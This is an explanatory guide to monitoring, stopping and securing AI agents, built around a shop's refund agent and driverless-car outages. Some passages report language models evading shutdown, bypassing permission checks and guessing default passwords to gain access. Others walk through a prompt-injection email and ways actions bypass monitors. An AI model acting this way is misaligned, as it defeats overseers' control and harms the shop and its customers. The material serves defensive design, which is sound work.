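The switch has to act early enough for the backup to work. Suppose a vehicle travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the backup brakes at 4 m/s², and 0.5 seconds pass between the switch's decision and the start of braking. The vehicle covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay and 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 m while braking, or 60 m in all. If the switch waits until an obstacle is 50 m away, the vehicle hits it at about 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. If a wet road halves the braking to 2 m/s², the vehicle needs 110 m to stop.

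A designer can also calculate a maximum speed from the distance at which the sensors detect a hazard. If they recognised standing water only from 40 m away, the vehicle would have to stay at or below 16 m/s wherever a road might flood. At that speed, it would travel 8 m during the delay and another 32 m while braking at 4 m/s². This maximum is about 36 mph, slightly below the 40 mph limit of the road where Waymo's car encountered the flood in April.

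The refund agent's backup can be a short program that sends a standard acknowledgement and puts the case in the staff queue. The shop can recover from an error until an email or payment goes out. Delaying emails would slow its answers, but it could hold every payment for an hour. That would give slower checks, such as one for a sudden run of claims with the same photograph, time to stop the payments.

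The design depends on whether the switch detects problems, and a recent experiment with robots suggests that this is the hard part. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a control layer in 1,000 simulated trials. It intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began, and other methods did about as well. In trials where conditions changed during an action, the layer detected 61.3% of the violations and the other methods detected none. Unsafe actions still continued in 22.2% of these trials, compared with 100% without the layer.

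### Measured results for software agents

Researchers tested several designs of monitor for software agents in 2025 and 2026. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule consists of an event, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, the monitor asks the user if the recipient is not a family member. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of permitted tool calls, with conditions on their details, and blocks everything else. A language model writes the list for each task and revises it as the agent learns more. A separate logic program checks whether each revision would permit anything new. If it would, the revision needs approval, which was the case for only 6% of revisions.

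*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole run instead of each action in isolation. A language model translates a tool's written instructions into formal rules, and a logic program checks each proposed action against these rules and the steps so far. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) places four short programs, called gates, in front of an airline's booking database. Each gate checks a proposed change against the airline's policy and the current booking. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applies five general rules, such as "no payment without prior approval", to recordings of earlier runs instead of running an agent.

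| Monitor | Tested by | Test | Violations | Useful or harmless work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Wang and colleagues | Tasks for a household robot | Hazardous tasks completed: 0%, against up to 79% without it | Safe tasks completed: 54.3%, against 58.6% |
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | Office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions | Successful attacks: 1.0%, against 39.9% | About as many tasks completed as before |
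| VIGIL | Li and colleagues | 152 recorded runs | Catches 69 of 72 | Flags 8 of 80 harmless runs |
| AgentSpec | Li and colleagues | The same runs | Catches 34 of 72 | Flags 12 of 80 |
| Progent | Li and colleagues | The same runs | Catches 40 of 72 | Flags 47 of 80 |
| Four gates | Reddy and colleagues | 50 airline service tasks, five runs each | Best gate blocks 161 cancellations, all rightly | Tasks completed: 42.0%, against 29.6% |
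| Five general rules | Kekatos and colleagues | Recorded office, travel and banking runs | Flag 70.1% of successful attacks | Flag 29.3% of harmless runs |

AgentSpec and Progent did much worse in Li and colleagues' test than in their own tests, mainly because violations in the 152 runs depended on the order of actions or on what had happened to a particular file. Li and colleagues selected and labelled those runs, which may have favoured their tool, VIGIL. The three tools performed almost equally on AgentDojo, a public benchmark where most violations can be seen in a single action. VIGIL caught 298 of 300, AgentSpec 290 and Progent 285.

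The checks themselves add little delay. AgentSpec took one to three milliseconds to evaluate a condition, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. VIGIL added 4.38 seconds per run on average, of which the check took only 0.27 seconds. Translating the rules with a language model took nearly all the rest, and an operator could store and reuse the translations.

The quality of the rules matters more than the speed. Wang and colleagues wrote AgentSpec's rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the zeros in the table show how well rules can work when the people writing them know the risks in advance. Rules written by a language model caught 87% of risky programs and prevented five of eight traffic violations. One of these rules banned the robot from pouring any liquid, even to water a plant. VIGIL made a similar error when it left the word "bulk" out of its translation of a rule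 about bulk calendar changes, and so flagged a change to a single appointment. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees hold only if its policies are correct and complete.

The airline experiment comes closest to the shop's situation. Without the gates, 78% of the agent's failures were silent, meaning the booking ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. The airline's tools accepted any well-formed request, even one that policy forbade. In one task, the customer gave false information to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without them at most once in 16, because the gate checked the booking rather than relying on the customer's account. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it completed in all five runs from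 8% to 26%.

The baggage gate was right in only 2 of the 42 cases it blocked, so the shop should audit each gate separately and not rely on an overall score. An agent may also fail to find the right action after a gate blocks a wrong one. In one task, the agent kept running into the same gate and never finished. The gates did not improve results on a set of retail tasks where the tools already enforced their own rules, which suggests that the shop should build limits into the tools themselves where it can.

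The main airline result comes from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% in a test that nobody has repeated. Current models are stronger than both and probably attempt fewer forbidden changes, so the gain in completed tasks may be smaller today. The gate blocks a forbidden cancellation whichever model attempts it.

General rules work poorly for an agent whose job is to pay people. In the banking part of the recordings, Kekatos and colleagues' rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. Many of these false alarms occurred because the recordings contain no approvals, so a rule about payments without approval fires at every payment. Across all the recordings, the rules fired before the final harmful action in 52.4% of successful attacks, only at that action in 17.7%, and never in the rest.

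Several recent designs have no such evidence behind them. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of an agent with the authority to pay refunds up to a certain amount. A particular refund within that limit may still need a manager's intervention, or fall in a seasonal period when the company allows none. They describe a benchmark for their system, AgentBound, but leave the results to a later release. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, measured only the core that makes the decisions. It takes a few microseconds for each one, but this doesn't indicate how many violations it would prevent in a working agent.

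### Actions that bypass the monitor

The most serious objection to all these tools is that a monitor can check only what passes through it. VIGIL missed a violation when an agent ran a script that created an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file. The monitor recorded only the call to the script, not what the script did. Progent is easy to install as a relay between an agent and its external tools, but in that setup it cannot protect against misuse of the agent's built-in tools. Kaul and colleagues exclude any agent that can reach outside systems directly. Kaptein and colleagues concede that an agent able to write and run code might bypass their monitor, and they assume that engineers build the system so that the monitor has full coverage.

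The objection is strong for coding agents, which need to run programs. It is much weaker for the refund agent, which has three tools and no way to run code. The shop can also keep the payment key inside the monitor, so that the agent never has it. Any request that bypasses the monitor then reaches the payment firm without a key and fails, so the monitor does not have to detect every attempt.

An attacker may also leave the monitor in place and corrupt the information it uses. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that checks where the agent obtained a payee's details. A single planted line defeated the simple version of the rule in 94 to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The attack stopped working when they tied the details to the particular lookup that produced them. For the same reason, the shop's monitor should read the order record directly and never accept the agent's report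 of its contents.

Staff can also carry out an action that the monitor would block if the agent tried it. When the agent refers a €300 claim to staff, a staff member makes the payment from her own screen. If she sees only the agent's summary, and the summary is wrong, the agent has in effect made a payment that its limits forbid. She needs to see the order and the customer's own messages.

Finally, the monitor can break down. Reddy and colleagues' gates let an action through if the gate crashed, to avoid blocking legitimate work. Kaptein and colleagues recommend blocking the action wherever a regulator requires guarantees, and Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that the system then refuses actions whenever the monitor is down. The shop can choose separately for each tool. During an outage, the shop can block refunds and emails, since a customer can wait a few hours for her money, and still let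 the agent look up orders for the staff.

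## Stopping, slowing down and resuming

A monitor can block a single refund, but the agent may make the same mistake repeatedly, for example by accepting the claim of every customer who sends a certain photograph. Staff then need to stop the agent entirely or restrict it.

### Forms of intervention

An agent that refuses new work finishes its open cases and takes no more. With reduced autonomy, it keeps working, but a person approves more of its actions. Withdrawing a tool or credential removes one ability and leaves the rest. A pause freezes the agent and saves its session history so that it can continue later, while termination ends the program and loses anything unsaved. A system may have to act before it reaches a safe state, as when a car pulls off the road. Undoing reverses earlier actions or makes up for them. Tallam's similar list also includes changing a proposed action and deferring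 one until some condition holds.

The shop's version might look like this, with invented times.

| Intervention | In the refund agent | Who may trigger it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new work | New messages go to staff; open cases continue | Any staff member, or the monitor | Within a minute |
| Reduce autonomy | Staff approve every refund, not only those above €100 | Any staff member, or the monitor | Within a minute |
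| Withdraw a credential | The payment key stops working; order lookups continue | Any staff member, or the monitor | Within seconds |
| Pause | All sessions freeze, with their history saved | Any staff member, or the monitor | Within a minute |
| Terminate | The program ends | The engineer on call | Within 15 minutes |
| Move to a safe state | The backup program acknowledges each open case and passes it to staff | The shift supervisor, or the monitor | Within five minutes |
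| Undo | Staff cancel held payments, reclaim wrong ones and send corrections | A manager | Held payments within the hour, the rest case by case |

A faulty agent that issues 30 refunds an hour, each of up to €100, can lose €50 a minute until it reaches the daily limit of €5,000. If a staff member needed 20 minutes to find a manager, the delay could cost €1,000. Any staff member on duty should therefore be able to withdraw the payment key, even though some will do so needlessly.

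Each customer should be able to ask for a person, but not to stop the whole agent, because anyone who can stop a system can sabotage it. In 2023, activists immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

Milder interventions also make it easier to act early. Until April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a driverless car company's permit. When cars from Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the department had to get Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. It can now order such a cut, or limit the cars to certain hours, roads and weather.

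### The argument for a stop button

Being able to switch a system off makes it safe only if someone notices the problem in time, the signal reaches the system, the system responds by stopping, the stopped system is safe, and its half-finished work does no harm. If each of these conditions held in 95% of emergencies, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about 77% of emergencies.

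### Noticing in time

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections. The city's director of emergency management, Mary Ellen Carroll, told a hearing in March 2026 that the trouble with the cars began almost immediately. Waymo did not suspend its service until the evening.

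The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's staff gave two explanations for the delay at the hearing. They wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and the electricity company's estimates of when the power would return proved too optimistic. Waymo seems to have delayed more because it expected the problem to pass than because it failed to see it. Wanting passengers to reach their destinations is also a better reason to finish trips than to accept new ones, and Waymo could have refused new trips earlier while letting the others finish.

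The shop can avoid some of this hesitation by choosing a threshold in advance. For example, the monitor could withdraw the payment key whenever the agent pays three times as many refunds in an hour as it normally does. Staff would then have to justify restarting payments rather than stopping them.

### Getting the signal through

During the power cut, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor finally contacted Waymo's executives himself. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which may have made it harder for cars and remote staff to communicate.

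A passenger in Wuhan, China, had a similar problem on 31 March 2026, when driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go stopped in the road. His car stood on a ring road for nearly two hours with lorries passing on both sides. His calls to the number shown on the car's screen were repeatedly cut off, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.

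Since July 2026, California has required driverless car companies to answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds, with staff who know the car's situation. Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars electronically. The company then has two minutes from receiving the order to direct its cars to leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The cars may need longer to get out, especially if the streets are jammed.

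Phone lines and networks will still fail sometimes, so the designer must decide what a system does when it loses contact. The shop could use a payment key that expires after five minutes unless a control program renews it. If a stop signal never reached the agent, staff could halt the renewals, and payments would stop with at most €250 more lost. Stopping automatically could be dangerous for a car, which might stop on a railway crossing.

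### Whether the system obeys

In published tests since 2025, some language models have disabled or evaded a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, and Anthropic's recent monitoring still found Mythos 5.1 bypassing safety or permission checks in rare cases. The shop should therefore stop its agent from outside the model rather than by asking the model to stop. If the surrounding software sends no more requests, the model produces no more output, and without the payment key no refund goes through. Qin and colleagues likewise place the human override for robots in a layer outside the agent.

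### Stationary cars in San Francisco

The stopped state also has to be safe. In automated driving, the equivalent of a safe state is a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that a car is meant to reach when it cannot continue its trip. One car waiting at a dark traffic light is probably quite safe, but hundreds doing the same can block a city.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. On one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests came at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer and added to the congestion.

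A simple calculation shows how this precaution could fail. Suppose 800 cars are on the road and 70 remote assistants each need one minute to answer a request. If each car requests help once every two hours, about seven requests arrive a minute, and hardly any car has to wait. If each car needs help after every eight minutes of driving, the assistants can't keep up. They release 70 cars a minute, which keeps only 560 moving. The other 240 are stopped at any given time, and each stop lasts about three and a half minutes. Waymo told the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants, and just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The other figures are invented. Not all the cars were there at once, and some assistants were presumably off duty.

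Waymo's explanation is plausible, but its account leaves out the scale of the disruption. Data it gave to a state regulator show 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That is about one stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, though some cars may have been stuck in traffic. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to be the number of stops rather than cars, about two for each car that entered the area.

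Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars don't need to contact remote staff at dark traffic signals, one of its directors said at a hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also gave its hotline staff more training and began to sort operational problems by urgency. At the hearing, it declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it had per car, or when it would expand its capacity to respond.

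The message to the fleet should prevent the same backlog, but it removes a check that Waymo once thought worthwhile, so someone should measure whether cars now make more mistakes at dark signals. The message also doesn't address other causes of mass stops. In November 2026 a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, and stationary Waymo cars caused jams again before the company paused its service, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

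During the power cut, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Parking is a better safe state than stopping in a traffic lane, but a car needs working software, a free space and a passable road to reach it. In Wuhan, at least 100 cars apparently could not do this and stopped in the middle of roads because of what police described as a system failure, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Gioino (2026) reports that some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads.

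Switching off the driving software can be even worse. In October 2021, a harmless rounding difference caused a Pony.ai test car to detect a mismatch in its location data. The driving system shut itself down, and the car hit a road sign within 2.5 seconds. A car must also stay stopped for as long as moving would be dangerous. In October 2023, a Cruise car stopped after hitting a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then moved off and dragged her 20 feet.

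California now requires companies to report stops in which a driverless car cannot continue and a person has to drive or retrieve it. Each report must include how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars of the same company were immobilised at the same time. The last item matters because a stop that is safe for one car may be unsafe when many cars stop at once.

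### Half-finished work

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer €60 for a broken vase, and someone stops it before it records the payment in the order. When the agent restarts, the order still shows no refund, so it pays another €60. If the agent recorded the payment first, a stop between the two steps would leave the order marked as refunded and the customer without her money. A monitor that holds both actions and releases them together shortens the time between them but cannot eliminate it, because the payment firm's computers and the shop's database are separate and one of them has to act first.

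The usual remedy is to make the payment idempotent, which means that repeating it has no further effect. In symbols, an operation *f* is idempotent if *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). Marking an order as paid is idempotent already, because marking it twice leaves it as it was after the first time. Paying €60 is not, but the shop and the payment firm can make it so with a unique reference:

1. The shop's software creates a reference for this refund and saves it with the status "started".
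2. It sends the payment request with the reference, and the payment firm stores the reference when it pays.
3. The software changes the status to "paid".

After a restart, the software finds refunds marked "started" and sends each request again with its original reference. It doesn't need to check whether the request went out before the stop. If the payment firm already has the reference, it returns the earlier result without paying again. If the request never went out, the firm pays the refund now.

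This works only if every attempt uses the same reference. Ordinary software should create it, because a model might make up a new one each time. If a staff member pays the customer herself while the agent is stopped, her payment needs the same reference. The payment firm may delete old references, so after a long stop the shop should first compare its records with the firm's list of payments. The monitor should add a refund to the daily total before the request goes out, or the total would leave out an interrupted payment.

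Idempotency prevents a second payment but can't reverse a wrong first one. For that, the shop needs compensating actions, which make up for the effects of earlier actions. Tallam adopts the saga pattern, an established method that divides a long task into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If the shop learns that the customer broke the vase herself, it can correct the accounts, ask for the €60 back and send her a second email. None of this fully restores the earlier situation, since she may have spent the money and has seen the first email.

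Tallam requires explicit authorisation for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email. The refund agent should also send the email last. If somebody stops it just before that step, the customer has her money but no explanation, and the software can send one later. Compensation can also fail. In Qin and colleagues' simulated trials, recovery succeeded only 90.7% of the time in a system designed for it. The shop therefore needs a list of failed compensations for staff to work through.

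### Interruption and suspension under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for stopping a high-risk system between its provider and its deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people overseeing the system to halt it in a safe state, detect anomalies, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These abilities must be proportionate to the circumstances. The article sets no maximum time for the halt and does not define a safe state, so a provider should state both in the instructions for use. It also does not mention half-finished work, which may make the halted state unsafe if, for example, customers could be paid twice.

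Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A night-shift worker who knows where the stop button is but needs a manager's permission to press it arguably lacks that authority.

Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend use when they have good reason to suspect a risk, even if no accident has happened. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities, according to the European Commission's text of the article. Suspension may have to happen in stages. For example, a hospital might have to move patients to another alarm system before switching the first one off.

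These duties do not apply yet, and the refund agent is probably not high-risk. The shop would still do well to adopt them. Article 26(5) does not specify when a deployer may start using the system again, so the deployer needs its own rule.

### Before the system resumes

Before the refund agent resumes, the shop should have:

- a written explanation of the cause, or a restriction that keeps the agent away from the problem if nobody has found the cause;
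- a test that reproduces the fault on the old version and passes on the new one;
- a completed check of every unfinished refund against the payment firm's records;
- a measurement of how long the stop took, and a fix if it was too slow;
- tighter limits for the first days, with a threshold for stopping again.

The engineer who repaired the agent should present this evidence, but the manager responsible for refunds should sign it off. The engineer may be too confident in the repair, and the manager will have to answer for further losses. If a fault exposed customers' data, the person responsible for data protection should sign as well. After a false alarm, a shift supervisor can restart the agent once she has checked the unfinished refunds.

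To get a restriction on its driverless cars lifted in California, a company applies to the DMV and submits data on how it has addressed the problem, so the regulator depends partly on the company's honesty. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video of its October 2023 crash before the part in which the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human. Whoever approves resuming a system should therefore have access to the complete logs, not only a summary by the people who want to resume.

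The shop also needs a plan for the backlog. Suppose the agent normally pays 96 refunds a day, averaging €25 each, or €2,400 in all. After a one-day stop, it has two days' refunds to pay, and the total of €4,800 is just under the daily limit of €5,000. After a two-day stop, the total is €7,200, so the agent would reach the limit and stop again. The shop can spread the payments over several days or have staff pay the oldest claims. It could also raise the limit, but the first day after a fault is a bad time to do that.

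## Securing a system that is in service

Security means keeping an adversary from changing what the system does, learning what it holds or taking it out of service. Someone who attacks the refund agent might redirect a payment, obtain another customer's address, or send so many messages that real customers get no answer. If the agent has a fault that makes it overpay some customers by chance, an attacker will look for an email that triggers it. He can also attack the safeguards, for example by editing the file that contains the €100 limit so that the monitor enforces a number he chose.

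### What needs protection

| Part | What an attacker could do | The shop's main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Hide instructions in an email, a photograph or a courier's delivery note | Checks outside the model on every action |
| Tools and credentials | Use a stolen payment key, or substitute a tool that copies customers' data | Keys that expire quickly, and a fixed list of tools |
| Memory | Leave a note that misleads the agent in later sessions | Separate notes for each customer, with a record of who wrote them |
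| Model weights | Copy them or replace them with altered ones | None of its own, because the AI company holds them |
| Configuration | Raise a limit or rewrite the system prompt | Two people approve each change |
| Logs | Erase his tracks, or read the customer data that logs collect | The agent can add entries but cannot read or change them |
| Update channel | Send out his own version of the software, or an old one with a known weakness | Signatures and version numbers |

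An attack on an agent's memory can outlast the session where it happens. If the agent saves a customer's false claim as a note about shop policy, it may act on that note when it replies to other people.

Stolen weights would matter less to the shop than to the AI company. A thief can already rent the same model and practise his emails on it, although with the weights he could try thousands on his own computers without anyone noticing. The theft is more serious for everyone else, because the thief can train away the model's refusals and use it without the company's monitoring.

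### An email to the refund agent

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts text into material the system reads so that the system will follow the attacker's instructions. Researchers call the attack direct when the attacker sends the text to the system and indirect when the system reads it in a document, a web page or a tool's output. The refund agent is vulnerable to both because it answers customers and reads courier records.

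Suppose a fraudster buys a lamp for €90 and receives it intact.

1. He writes that the lamp arrived broken. Below his signature he adds a paragraph that looks like an internal notice from the shop's returns team. According to the notice, staff have already inspected photographs of this lamp, and the agent should pay without asking for any.
2. The surrounding software joins the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the session's history and the email into a single sequence of text.
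3. The model uses the whole sequence to choose its next output. Markers show which part came from the shop and which from the customer, and training has taught the model to give the shop's part more weight. This is only a learned tendency, so the notice can still affect the choice.
4. The model takes the notice for the shop's own, skips its usual request for a photograph and proposes a refund of €90.
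5. The monitor finds that the amount, the card and the hour are all within the limits, and the payment goes through.

The fraudster gained little, because he could have got the same result by sending a photograph of somebody else's broken lamp. If the notice had given a new bank account for the refund, the monitor would have blocked it. Injection is most dangerous when an agent can do things that the attacker could never openly ask for, such as reading strangers' orders.

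*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) mentions EchoLeak, a real flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. The flaw allowed an attacker to extract data without the victim clicking on anything.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, traces agent hijacking to systems that do not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Databases had the same weakness earlier, when programs pasted a visitor's text into a command. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because they receive both instructions and data as text to interpret.

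### Why a text filter is not enough

Filtering out suspicious text before the model reads it is difficult, partly because honest emails also contain instructions. For example, the shop wants the agent to consider "Please refund the lamp to my card". The fraudster's notice differs mainly in that its writer claims an authority they don't have, and a filter can't reliably detect that from the wording.

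An attacker can also rewrite the text of an attack until it gets past a defence. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers in 2025 used a language model to vary their attacks against twelve published defences. This raised the attacks' success rate from almost zero to more than 90%. The defences had looked strong because their developers had tested them with fixed texts.

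A filter is still worth having if it is cheap, because it stops careless attackers and gives staff early warning. The shop should not rely on it to protect the money.

### Attack rates since January 2025

In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published tests of attacks on an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. The strongest known attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks, and tried them on others. The best succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

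CAISI also repeated attacks with five different goals 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. Some attacks therefore seem to fail nearly every time, while others soon succeed.

Later tests used stronger models and more varied attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. All 13 models failed at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that worked on the more robust models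 often worked on less robust ones, but seldom the reverse.

Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replaced the human attackers with 16 cooperating AI agents, which shared notes and their best attempts. Together, the agents could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. In one scenario, the target model books a tutoring session, and text planted in the booking tool's reply is meant to make the model record a blood pressure reading.

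Two tests used a wider mix of targets. *INFUSE* (2026) measured agents from several model families, and *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted instructions in documents that models use to write compliance records. AI companies also publish results for their own models, including Anthropic (reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*) and OpenAI (reported by Cross).

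| Reported by | Model attacked | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best known attack, then best new one | 11%, then 81% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human competitors | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| INFUSE | Several model families | Benchmark attacks, no added defence | 19.6% of runs on average |
| When the Spec Sheet Lies | Claude Sonnet 5 | Planted documents | 10.7% |
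| When the Spec Sheet Lies | Three small open-weight models | Planted documents | 83.8% to 89.7% |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Cross | GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 2.9% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | Cooperating AI agents, up to 320 attempts | 34% of scenarios |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | The same | 99% of scenarios |

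The rows are not directly comparable, because the result depends heavily on the attacker. When weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, none succeeded within 150 attempts in any scenario. When another copy of Argon attacked it, the attack succeeded within 150 attempts in 13% of scenarios. The stronger attacker was better at making the unwanted action look as if the user's task required it. A low attack success rate may therefore rise later even if the defended system doesn't change, because attackers can rent better models.

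Kurakin and colleagues' figures probably overstate the danger in two respects. The attacks' goals were mostly harmless, so a model had little reason to refuse them, and Google's defences outside the model were switched off. In a smaller test with those defences on, the attack succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

Averages can also hide a weak point. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Claude Sonnet 5 resisted every attempt to override its instructions outright and at least 95% of three other kinds of attack. Attacks still succeeded 10.7% of the time on average, so some other kind must have worked much more often. Similarly, Anthropic's Opus 5 blocked every attack in 129 browser scenarios, but some attacks succeeded on Gray Swan's broader benchmark.

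Even a 2.9% success rate is high for an agent that anyone can email. If each email were an independent trial, a fraudster would have an even chance of at least one success in 24 emails. He would learn less from each failure than the attackers in Kurakin and colleagues' test, who received a score for every attempt. The shop can also slow him down by passing a customer to staff after two blocked actions. But it should still expect some attacks to succeed, and design the system to limit what they can achieve.

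### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Least privilege means giving a system only the access its current task needs, for only as long as it needs it. An agent that answers questions about one customer's lamp doesn't need read access to every order from the past 12 months.

The shop can issue a new credential for each case. When a customer has proved who she is, ordinary software creates a token, a piece of data that other programs accept as proof of permission. The token allows the agent to read her orders and request a refund for one of them, and it expires after 15 minutes. The model never chooses the token's scope. If the agent follows an injected instruction to read a stranger's order, the database rejects the request.

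The token is useful only for asking the monitor to pay. The payment key still stays inside the monitor and needs renewing every five minutes. A thief who copies the token can at most trigger one refund to the customer's own card. If he copies the payment key instead, he can bypass the monitor and refund any order in full until the key expires. He could do much more damage if he also took over the program that renews the key, so that program should run on a different computer.

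Short-lived credentials also help against an agent that seeks access on its own initiative. Anthropic gave Claude models computer tasks that began at a login screen, without supplying a password. All the models tested tried to get credentials in every task, for example by guessing common ones such as "admin123". Anthropic found that some of its training tasks had rewarded this. An agent can therefore get into an internal tool that has a default password, whatever the agent's formal permissions are.

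### Agent identity

An agent should also have its own identity. If the refund agent used a staff member's account, its refunds would appear in the logs under that person's name, and the shop could not lock out the agent without locking out the staff member too. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates and listing it in a trusted registry. Other services refuse any agent or key that is not in the registry.

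When an agent calls a service, the service sends a new random number, and the agent's software signs it with a secret key to prove its identity. The service checks the signature with the matching public key. An eavesdropper who records the signature cannot reuse it, because the next number will be different. The secret key belongs in the software surrounding the model, where the model cannot read it, so no prompt can make the model reveal it.

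However, identity shows only which program made a request, not who caused it to do so. The joint guidance gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that acts for someone with low ones. The per-case token defends against this by giving the refund agent no more access to orders than the customer it is serving has.

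### Keeping data away from decisions

Permissions limit what a deceived agent can do. Other designs are meant to keep untrusted text from determining which actions the agent takes. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

CaMeL uses two models. The first receives only the trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can only fill in values for the program. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may see it. Before each tool call, the software checks these labels against a policy.

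In the refund agent, the trusted request is the shop's own procedure for broken goods. The program might run as follows:

1. Ask the second model for the order number and for one complaint type from a fixed list.
2. Look up the order and check that it belongs to the verified customer.
3. Take the price and the payment card from the order record.
4. Ask for a photograph and send it to the program that checks for copies.
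5. Request the refund, and then send a standard email.

The fraudster's fake notice now reaches only the second model. It may change the order number or the complaint type, but it cannot affect which card is used or raise the amount. It also cannot remove the request for a photograph, because the program already included that step before anyone opened the email.

The labels matter when the agent sends text on to someone else. Suppose it is about to quote a courier's delivery note in an email. The label shows that the note came from the courier and concerns one customer, so the software can allow it to be sent only to her. The earlier two-state rule was more restrictive because it blocked all further emails to the courier once the agent had read any customer's data. With labels, the software can still allow emails to the courier that contain no customer data.

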